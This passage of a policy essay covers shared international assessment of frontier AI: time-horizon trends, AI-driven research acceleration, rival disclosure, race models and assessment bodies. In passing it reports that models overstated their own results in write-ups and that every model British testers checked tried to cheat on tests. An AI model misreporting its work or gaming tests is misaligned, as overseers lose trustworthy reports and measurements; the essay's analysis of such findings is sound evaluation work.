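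The critique is persuasive about the level of ability. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. An official who read "27 hours" as more than three days of ordinary research would be badly misled. The critique is weaker on the rate of progress. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, but four months of data from one company is very little. Even if real work always lags the benchmarks by a factor of ten, the warning still applies, with a delay of about a year at one doubling every 3.6 months.

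Inventing something new seems to be harder for models than completing assigned work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, they achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method and still did not fully solve the task. Similarly, METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations from its November tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review.

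AI can still speed up research a good deal without having the ideas. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic in October and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

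Other governments can't check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published data can also be interpreted in more than one way. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's graph and finds that the data fit quite well with a single jump at the first Mythos model, which would not recur every year, followed by progress 1.6 times as fast as before.

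Forecasters also disagree about what a doubled pace implies. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. Davidson thinks the evidence for the first step is much stronger than before and so expects full automation sooner. The second step is less certain because new ideas require experiments, which need chips that extra AI researchers can't supply. The doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that a compute shortage would prevent any large speed-up, but a shortage could still limit the speed-up later.

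Governments can make a shared assessment without settling that argument now. They could ask each frontier developer what share of research tasks its agents complete, broken down by length and type, as OpenAI has published. If that share kept rising at several companies while results on tests of invention stayed near Epoch AI's 15%, governments could expect faster but probably not runaway progress. If models also began to pass those tests, governments would have good reason to stop planning around a seven-month lag.

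### Where trend lines mislead

Time horizon estimates are least reliable at the frontier, where governments most need them. When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the few remaining tasks determine its score. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the task set it had at the time, which is one reason it built harder tasks.

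Small analytical choices can change the measured trend. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the time horizons of recent models much more than those of older ones, which lowered some recent figures by up to 20%. Changing the tasks had a larger effect on the trend. When METR expanded its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days (METR, 2026). This raised estimated annual growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold, although the models had not changed.

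For a fixed set of tasks, estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more dependable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. An untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong too. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning tasks, estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's 131 days, but puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure.

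Even if AI time horizons double steadily, progress may not be steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend line fitted across both ranges counts the two increases as equal progress.

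Developers can also influence their position by choosing which results to publish or by training towards well-known tests. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them, yet the Epoch index places it almost four points below Sol. K3 was much further behind the top American models on CAISI's browser-attack test. These results don't prove that Moonshot tuned K3 to its chosen tests, since models have real strengths and weaknesses. But a government worried about cyberattacks should use the lag on cyber tests and prefer test items that no developer has seen.

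Published trends mostly leave out models that developers have not released. Suppose American companies use each new model internally for three months before release, while Chinese companies release theirs at once. The measured lag is seven months, but the real lag would then be ten. If Chinese companies waited three months and American companies released at once, the real lag would be four. The trends also miss some released models. METR's list of horizons lacked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for a time, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models.

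Forecasts add their own errors, even when the past data are good. A government that had extended Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models to June 2026 would have expected a best score of about 144 on Epoch's index, but the best model scored 162. Changes in trend are hard to date even in hindsight. Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October.

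Forecasters can also overreact to a surprise. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. In March, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. The new tasks make the comparison inexact, but the original forecast looks fairly accurate. A government that had abandoned it in March because of one very uncertain measurement might have regretted doing so.

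States could guard against both mistakes by recording a forecast with a range when they sign an agreement, and by agreeing to meet if a later result falls outside it. They would need to keep a few older models available and rerun them whenever the tests changed, so that a new edition of an index could not trigger a meeting by itself. Under a rule based on Epoch AI's 90% range, Claude Fable 5.2's result would have fallen almost exactly at the edge of the range, and the parties would probably have been wise to meet anyway.

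## What rivals gain and lose by disclosing

Suppose American and Chinese officials had held such a meeting in November 2026. Both delegations could have read the published scores beforehand, so the useful questions would have been about things neither side publishes, such as whether an American company was already using a much stronger model internally, or how many chips a Chinese developer could spare for its next training run. Each delegation would have wanted the other's answers but hesitated to give its own.

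### How secrecy inflated the missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). American analysts could monitor the test flights, but they couldn't see how many missiles the Soviet Union was making or where it was installing them. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) records their estimates. In December 1957 the analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 they put the actual number at 10 to 25, which was still somewhat high.

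The analysts had decided that they could not take a lack of firm evidence as a sign that there were no missiles. This was reasonable given Soviet secrecy, but it left little to limit their estimates. Soviet leaders encouraged the overestimation. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts Premier Nikita Khrushchev's declaration that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". By the time the United States discovered its error, it had 40 ICBMs to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The paper suggests that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few it had.

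Chinese officials judged Mythos without access to it, and American officials cannot see what Chinese developers run internally.

But the missile gap is weaker evidence for disclosure than its fame suggests. The United States corrected its estimates with its own intelligence, including aerial and satellite photographs, according to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*. Most of the American build-up came after the correction. Some officials also resisted the new evidence. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) records that the US Air Force's intelligence chief still believed the Soviets had about 50 launchers, partly because their foreign policy was so aggressive. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but made better estimates of the ICBM force, so a joint assessment between allies might have reduced the error without any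 Soviet disclosure.

Soviet leaders also had a good reason to hide the truth. The September 1961 estimate describes their launch complexes as large, unprotected and highly vulnerable to attack. An honest declaration detailed enough to be believed would have shown American planners how few targets they needed to destroy.

Disclosure can also let rivals verify each other's restraint. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) challenges the usual explanation that rivals can't limit their weapons because each fears the other will cheat in secret. A state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in. In the paper's model, if inspectors learn only whether the state is arming, the two sides can always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

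AI developers face a version of this problem. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September 2026 that called for a slowdown to improve safety and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. Anyone who holds both views needs to know whether Chinese developers are slowing down too.

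### A race in which knowledge adds to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the classic argument on the other side, using a model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

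Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than risk-taking.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. They compare three situations, which are easiest to understand with two teams.

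With no information, neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same s, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

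s = μ / (2e),

so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(2e). If μ is at least 2e, both teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

With private information, each team knows only its own capability. A strong team can afford to be careful, while a weak one has to gamble, and the equilibrium is

s = x / (e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. The stronger team still wins, so the danger is greatest when both teams are weak. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk is 1 − 2μ/(3(e + 1)), or (e + 1)²/(3μ²) once μ exceeds e + 1.

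With public information, both teams know both capabilities. The leader then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows:

s = lead / e,

again up to a maximum of 1. At that level the laggard has nothing to gain by taking more risks to overtake. For μ of at least e, the formula for the average risk simplifies to e/μ − e²/(3μ²).

Suppose that enmity is 1, μ is 1.5, and the teams' capabilities are 1.0 and 0.9. The risk of disaster, which is one minus the winner's safety, is 25% with no information, 50% with private information and 90% with public information. If the weaker team's capability is 0.1 instead, the risk with public information falls to 10%, while the other two risks stay the same. Public information makes a race much more dangerous when the teams are close in capability and much safer when they are far apart. The table gives the average risk over all pairs of capabilities for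 three combinations of enmity and μ.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when developers know nobody's capabilities, including their own. Real developers test their own models, so their practical choice is between keeping the results private and disclosing them. Between bitter rivals, disclosure makes almost no difference in one case and doubles the risk in the other. Between milder rivals in a race where skill counts for little, it lowers the risk by 14 points. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour more sharing when enmity and the importance of capability are both low, and more secrecy when either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements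 need.

The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With the values in the table's top row but five teams instead of two, the risk is between 70% and 75% whatever the teams know. The United States and China each have several developers, so a race between them may be closer to the five-team case than to the two-team one.

The model leaves out the main benefit of disclosure that the missile gap suggests, which is correcting overestimates of a rival. Teams in the model may not know a rival's capability, but they know the true range of possibilities and don't assume the worst. American analysts in 1957 didn't know the range of possible Soviet capabilities. If a government tends to overestimate its rivals, private information is more dangerous than the table implies, and disclosure looks better by comparison.

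### When information helps

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by adding luck. In their version,

chance that state A wins = σ(m × (A's score − B's score)),

where σ is again an S-shaped curve and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20.

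When luck plays a large part, a state gains little by cutting corners, even if it knows the race is close. It can still benefit from learning that the race is not close, because both sides can then relax. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Disclosure is therefore most harmful between hostile states that are nearly level in a race that a small lead is likely to decide, and most helpful when the states are far apart or the research is still unpredictable.

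Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched its first satellite in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own programme and launched one four months later. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. This set off no race because its rivals did not know how far behind they were. These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they are poor evidence of how often it does, since there is only one for each combination of a small or large gap and public or private information. South Africa's rivals might also have had other reasons not to build a bomb.

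Learning that the gap is wide may not calm everyone either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that when competitors are moderately hostile, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A state that expects to lose badly to an enemy may decide that it has little to lose by taking the risk.

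Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose judging it indirectly, by how fast and how certain progress looks to states. In 2023 they used language models as an example of hype that could make a race seem more decisive than it was. That example is less convincing now that some forecasters expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers by 2027. But two American companies reached the same record score within about a week of each other in November, so a small lead is not yet very decisive.

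I think these conditions favour disclosure while leads are still short-lived, and more caution once AI does most of the research. If so, governments would need to agree what to disclose before the race becomes decisive, when agreement will also be easiest. Knowing the gap between rivals could also help with later bargains. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The two sides would struggle to agree on terms without some idea of who is ahead.

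### Inspectors and spies

The race models concern the effect of knowing how capable a rival is. Coe and Vaynman study everything else a state reveals in order to be believed. For example, inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In their model, a deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be thorough enough to deter cheating, and it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If t is the level of monitoring, the two sides need

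t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max,

where t_min is the least that would deter cheating and t_max is the most that the inspected state can safely allow. When t_min is higher than t_max, no level of inspection works and both sides keep arming, even though a deal would have left them better off.

Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors could not question that office's staff or search the presidential palaces without learning how to reach Saddam. American officials interpreted the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

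The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can make a deal easier to reach by limiting what inspections reveal. The United States first proposed inspections of any site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides settled for more limited visits. At one missile factory, inspectors used a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

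AI is a hard case because an agreement would need a lot of monitoring and states can safely allow only a little. Coe and Vaynman expect more monitoring to be necessary when a capability is small, quick to produce and hard to tell from civilian products, and they name cyber weapons as harder to monitor than warships. States can safely allow less monitoring when other secrets are close to what inspectors need to see. A shared assessment is easier than an arms treaty in one respect, because it needs only rough totals of computing power.

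### The trade-off for each kind of information

Disclosing total compute involves the mildest trade-off. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily count ships that took years to build. Large data centres are similarly hard to hide. But a rival's inspectors would get close to the model weights if they visited to check what the chips were doing. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors could also learn about the hardware's vulnerabilities and the site's security systems. China has a further reason to be cautious about disclosing even its total, because the United States could compare an honest figure with known sales and production, estimate how many chips smugglers had supplied, and try to close their routes.

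A capability score reveals little by itself, but the evidence that makes it believable reveals much more, because other testers need to know the prompts and tools behind it and ideally read the transcripts. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a rival can use good elicitation techniques directly to improve its own models. For example, evaluators once got much better results by telling models to think step by step, and some developers now build that instruction into their reasoning models. A precise test for a dangerous capability can also help a developer that is trying to create that capability, by showing whether each attempt is an improvement.

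Letting a rival test a model is also risky because the rival could train its own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. China called the accusation groundless. American officials who believe the accusation are unlikely to let a Chinese institute send thousands of prompts to an unreleased model.

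Some of the most sensitive information is about developers. If the United States told China that a company's security would stop criminals but not a foreign intelligence service, Chinese intelligence would learn that a theft could succeed. An incident report can also show attackers how to exploit a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. The other government mainly needs to know whether the company meets an agreed standard, and it can usually wait for the details of an incident until the weakness is fixed.

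Disclosing progress is different because the conclusion may be more dangerous to share than the evidence for it. Governments lose nothing by exchanging published trends, and the share of research tasks that a company's agents complete reveals little about how the company trained them. But this evidence might show that a rival is about to pull ahead or that the two sides are almost level, and the race models predict the most danger when rivals know they are level. Better protection for the underlying secrets would not reduce that danger.

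### Telling different people different things

One partial answer is to vary how much is disclosed by audience, as Belfield suggests for training runs, but to add a third audience besides the public and governments. This would be a small technical body that sees the transcripts and test items and reports only its conclusions.

Coe and Vaynman think that such a third party could in principle remove the trade-off, because it could see everything but reveal only whether a state is complying. In practice, both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and free of the rival's spies. The UN inspectors in Iraq did not meet the second condition. An AI body would be an obvious target for spies because its staff would know more about both countries' models than almost anyone else.

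The public and government tiers already exist in the EU's rules for developers. The technical tier is much less ready for use between rivals. The network of safety institutes has the most relevant experience, but China is not a member.

A narrower form of disclosure covers only accidents and attacks. In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, and the two countries then agreed to set up a communication channel, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that a notification system would not require the two sides to establish strategic trust first. Contact points and agreed categories of incident could help them work out whether an attack was deliberate.

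That is a real benefit, because a government facing an unexplained cyberattack by AI agents will have little time to find out who sent them. But such a channel is easy to neglect. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. An AI channel has a further problem, because the proposal does not yet involve companies, which usually learn of an incident before governments do.

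### Tests that keep the secrets in

Rivals could also test each other's models without direct access to them. Suppose a Chinese institute writes 200 new programming tasks and sends them in encrypted form to an American developer. The developer publishes a hash of its model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. On an agreed day the institute releases the key. The developer then has a few hours to run the tasks and return the answers for grading, which is too little time to train the model on the tasks.

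Governments could start doing this immediately because it needs no new technology. Each set of tasks works only once, because the developer has then seen it, but the institute can publish the tasks afterwards so that others can repeat the test on open-weight models. A more serious weakness is that the developer can submit a weaker model or put little effort into its prompts. Unlike Khrushchev, who had a reason to look strong, a company that wants to avoid restrictions has a reason to look weak. The hash shows that the developer used the same file as in another test, but not that the file is its best model.

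A more ambitious version would use protected hardware. Both sides would load their secrets into a machine that runs the test and releases only the score, so the institute could reuse its tasks. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues described early proofs of concept for test environments that keep the test data private. But the institute could not read the transcripts. This matters because British testers found that every model they checked for cheating had tried to cheat. A program inside the machine could look for cheating but would miss some cases that a person would catch.

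Both sides would also have to trust the machine. China might not trust an American chip, and either side could hide a backdoor in equipment they developed together. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

Cryptography could eventually replace some of that trust. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular score, or that a training run used no more than a stated amount of compute. Bucknall and colleagues called the methods for verifying how chips are used "nascent" and considered formal proofs about the behaviour of language models severely underdeveloped, so governments should not plan a near-term exchange around either.

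Even a perfect sealed test would reveal its result. Rivals who worry about learning that they are evenly matched could agree to release less than a full score, such as whether a model is above a set threshold of cyber capability. This would work like the sensor at the missile factory, which revealed one fact about each missile. The assessment would be less informative, however. If two governments learn only that both their best models are above the threshold, they know that both need to protect their weights, but not who is ahead.

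### What leaks least

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that, of four areas where rivals could cooperate, research on verification methods and shared protocols carry the least risk. Verification mostly confirms claims the parties have already made, so it need not reveal anything new about a model. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting weights, mostly record what all sides already know. Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are riskier because a rival could divert computing resources or learn sensitive methods from the tests.

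There are encouraging precedents from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident. The two countries later worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

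This ranking is awkward for a shared assessment, which depends heavily on evaluations, but the risk varies widely by subject. Testing whether a model invents facts requires no knowledge of weapons or power grids, and public testing software reveals little about a country's systems. Rivals could use harmless subjects to agree on how to run and report tests, and apply the same methods separately to cyber and biological capabilities. They would have to accept each other's results in those areas with less evidence.

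### Talks as a source of intelligence

Rivals can also disclose information in talks. In July 2026 Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that talks with China on AI were a matter of self-preservation, because the United States would learn from them where China was going, how it was getting there, and what had succeeded or failed. Chow reported that Chu asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

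This argument is persuasive in Washington, where an official who wants talks has to explain what the United States will get from them, but it is a bad one to make in front of Chinese officials. A Chinese official who read the remark could reasonably conclude that American delegates would treat an admission about a safety problem as a lead for export controls or espionage. Lim and Kok also quote an analyst who says China already sees a "zero sum" American attitude as the main problem in the competition.

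Both sides will use talks to learn about each other, as a shared assessment requires. Talks are damaged when one side uses them to look for weaknesses outside the agreed agenda. The two governments could reduce suspicion of this by agreeing on the questions in advance and answering them at the same time. Unofficial meetings are an easier way to try this, since participants can discuss methods and risks without speaking for their governments. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) draws on seven years of such talks on AI and national security.

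No format will help if the governments don't want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that arms control experts discuss at length how rivals could prove compliance without exposing themselves to espionage, but that the rivals must first be open to a deal. If China takes part in AI talks mainly to avoid blame for refusing, it can protect itself by sending delegates who know little about its models. The United States can do the same, and the two governments will then know little more about each other than they did before.

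## The bodies that turn evidence into a joint judgement

Governments that learn little from each other in talks can still learn from the same report if people they all trust write it. Before German, Brazilian and Chinese officials could have treated the British results on Mythos as a common basis for decisions, someone would have had to compare those results with other evidence, judge how much weight they deserved, and explain the conclusion in words a minister could use.

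Four bodies now help turn evidence into a joint judgement. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews published research. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025. NAAIMES, the network of safety institutes, tests models and compares methods. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published its report on frontier AI in November 2026 and plans to produce one every year.

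### From a test result to an agreed sentence

A body's mandate determines whether its experts may consider a finding. Bengio's team covers only general-purpose AI and its risks, so the Mythos results fall within its subject. The UN panel covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of all AI, but the General Assembly limited it to non-military uses. The World Internet Conference also excludes military uses. Chinese officials feared Mythos as an offensive cyber weapon, so neither the panel nor the conference could have fully addressed China's greatest concern. NAAIMES has the narrowest task, since its members have agreed on some ways to measure models but not on how to interpret the scores.

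The choice of experts affects who will believe the result. Pouget and colleagues note that the British government alone set the procedures for Bengio's report and gave the chair full editorial control. Only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, took part at first. The UN panel has a broader base. The Secretary-General chose the candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. No more than two members may share a nationality, so the United States and China can hold at most four of the 40 seats between them, although their companies build nearly all the leading models.

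The World Internet Conference's report has two Chinese co-leads and one British one. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the model developer MiniMax, along with the British Standards Institution and the French safety group SaferAI. They do not include DeepSeek, Moonshot or any American frontier developer. The writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference's staff. An American official would probably see the report as a Chinese one with foreign advice, much as a Chinese official might see Bengio's report as British.

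Access to data is the weakest step for all the bodies that write assessments. Bengio's team relied only on published sources for its first report and, according to Pouget and colleagues, had no way to take in classified or proprietary data. It could have used the British institute's public account of Mythos but not the transcripts behind it. The UN panel is in much the same position, because the General Assembly asked it to synthesise existing research. The World Internet Conference drew on published evaluations, public incident records and expert opinion. Only the safety institutes run the models and read the transcripts themselves. Their network therefore has the best evidence, but it also has the least authority to draw conclusions from that evidence. The UN panel, which has the widest political backing, has no data access of its own.

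A drafter then has to summarise the evidence, and could report the British result as "AI can now attack company networks by itself" or as "one model completed a simulated attack on an undefended network in three of ten attempts". A minister will remember the shorter version, which is also more likely to mislead. With three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A careful drafter could therefore say with high confidence that Mythos sometimes finishes the attack, but could not say whether it usually does.

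The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns probabilities to the words its reports use for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. The experts separately rate how good the evidence is and how far they agree. An AI assessment could adopt the same scale immediately. It would help most with forecasts, where one government can read "may soon" as six months and another as five years.

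Governments play only a small part in reviewing any of these texts. The countries' nominees to Bengio's advisory panel can comment, but the chair decides. Governments appointed the UN panel's members, who serve in a personal capacity, and no government approves their conclusions. The panel presents an annual summary report to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss it. The General Assembly wanted the report to be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. The World Internet Conference states that its findings do not represent the position of any country. These arrangements keep diplomats from weakening the science, but they also make the findings easy for governments to disown. The United States could decline to back the second edition of Bengio's report without disputing its contents.

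When experts disagree, readers need to know what they disagree about. Members of Bengio's advisory panel could record dissenting views, and the Irish representative to the interim report did so, expressing concern that its general tone was "excessively negative". A complaint about tone is hard to act on, and the American intelligence estimate of September 1961 offers a better example. It included the Air Force's higher figure for Soviet launchers beside the main one, so the president could see who disagreed, by how much and why. In the Mythos case, a similar dissent might have recorded that one institute expected the model to fail against active defenders and another did not, and named the test that would settle the question.

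The last step, updating, is continuous. When the first full edition of Bengio's report appeared in January 2025, it included a note from the chair about OpenAI's o3 model, whose test results had arrived after the writing was finished. The team published two shorter "key updates" that October and November. The second edition followed in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

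Suppose a team publishes once a year and stops collecting evidence two months before publication. Its evidence is two months old on the first day and 14 months old just before the next edition, or eight months old on average. If the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rises by 14 points a year, the report is on average about 9 points behind the frontier, slightly more than the usual gap between American and Chinese models. Publishing every six months would cut the average age of the evidence to five months and the lag to about 6 points.

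### Assessing the governments

The World Internet Conference also assessed how ready governments are, which the other three have not attempted on this scale. Its writing group used public information up to 31 August 2026 to score 24 countries on 22 indicators in six areas. Most countries were relatively well prepared in their institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and holding companies to account.

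On several indicators, including the reporting of incidents and near misses, fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements. This matters to anyone designing an international alert system, because a government cannot pass on a warning that it never received from its own companies.

Public documents are an uneven guide to readiness, though. A country with a published law and nobody to enforce it may score better than one with a capable but secret testing programme. This method would miss nearly all of the American framework for testing cyber capabilities, because its criteria are classified. The World Internet Conference asks readers not to treat the study as a ranking of countries, which seems wise because the writing group chose the sample for its own purposes.

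The rest of the report is closer to Western views than its origins might suggest. The writing group considers crime, false information and failures in critical systems the most pressing concerns, and says experts still have a poor understanding of what could trigger a catastrophe. But for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. Leaders of 20 mostly Western and middle-sized countries had asked for much the same two months earlier.

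### What the climate panel gained by being slow

The IPCC is the usual model for a joint scientific judgement, and it works very differently from all four bodies. Its scientists write long reports based on peer-reviewed research. Representatives of 195 member states then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Pouget and colleagues credit this process with a high level of political support, which lets governments build the findings directly into national and international policy. A government that has debated and accepted a sentence will find it awkward to dismiss it later as foreign propaganda.

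A full IPCC assessment cycle takes five to seven years. At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's index would rise by 70 points in five years, three and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The trend can't be reliably projected that far ahead, but even at a much slower rate, such a report would be out of date by the time governments approved it. The IPCC can move faster on a narrow question, but its special report on 1.5°C of warming still took nearly three years, from governments' request in December 2015 to their approval of the summary in October 2018.

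Line-by-line approval also lets politicians influence the science. Pouget and colleagues report that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Approval does not guarantee that governments will later support a report. Two months after the 1.5°C summary, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the annual climate conference "welcome" the report that their representatives had helped to approve.

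Pouget and colleagues developed their proposals from a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford University held in July 2024. They concluded that no single body could do everything. Including more countries makes a report more legitimate but slower to produce. Its scope would also have to expand, since many governments care more about sharing in AI's benefits than about its dangers. Peer review improves rigour but excludes the newest evidence, much of which companies hold.

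They proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments deeply involved in writing it, because the process of reaching agreement has political value in itself. A separate body of independent scientists would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. The network of safety institutes could host the annual report, but the network's future was uncertain. Another possible host, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), had done similar work but had a somewhat exclusive membership. The International Science Council was also an option and was less geopolitically contentious, but it had weaker funding. The two reports would share some experts and events, but too close a connection could slow the scientists or make the UN report less inclusive.

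The General Assembly chose a panel of independent experts who report every year, which is close to the design that Pouget and colleagues warned against for the UN. They feared that a scientist-led process there would dilute the material on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The danger is real, because an annual deadline and a very broad subject leave little room for depth, and no government has to endorse the result. However, a panel that needed the approval of 193 governments might have produced nothing before 2030.

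The 24 people who wrote the 2024 paper hoped for coordination, and some of it has happened through individuals. One of the 24, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, is the British co-lead of the World Internet Conference's report.

Their division of labour could also apply within a single assessment. Governments could approve the parts that change slowly, line by line and perhaps every two years: what "can attack a small network by itself" means, which tests count as evidence for it, and how to express confidence. Scientists could then decide within weeks which new models meet the definition, without further approval. A minister who disliked the answer would have to reject a definition that their own government had approved, which is harder than ignoring a report from abroad.

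### Washington and Beijing

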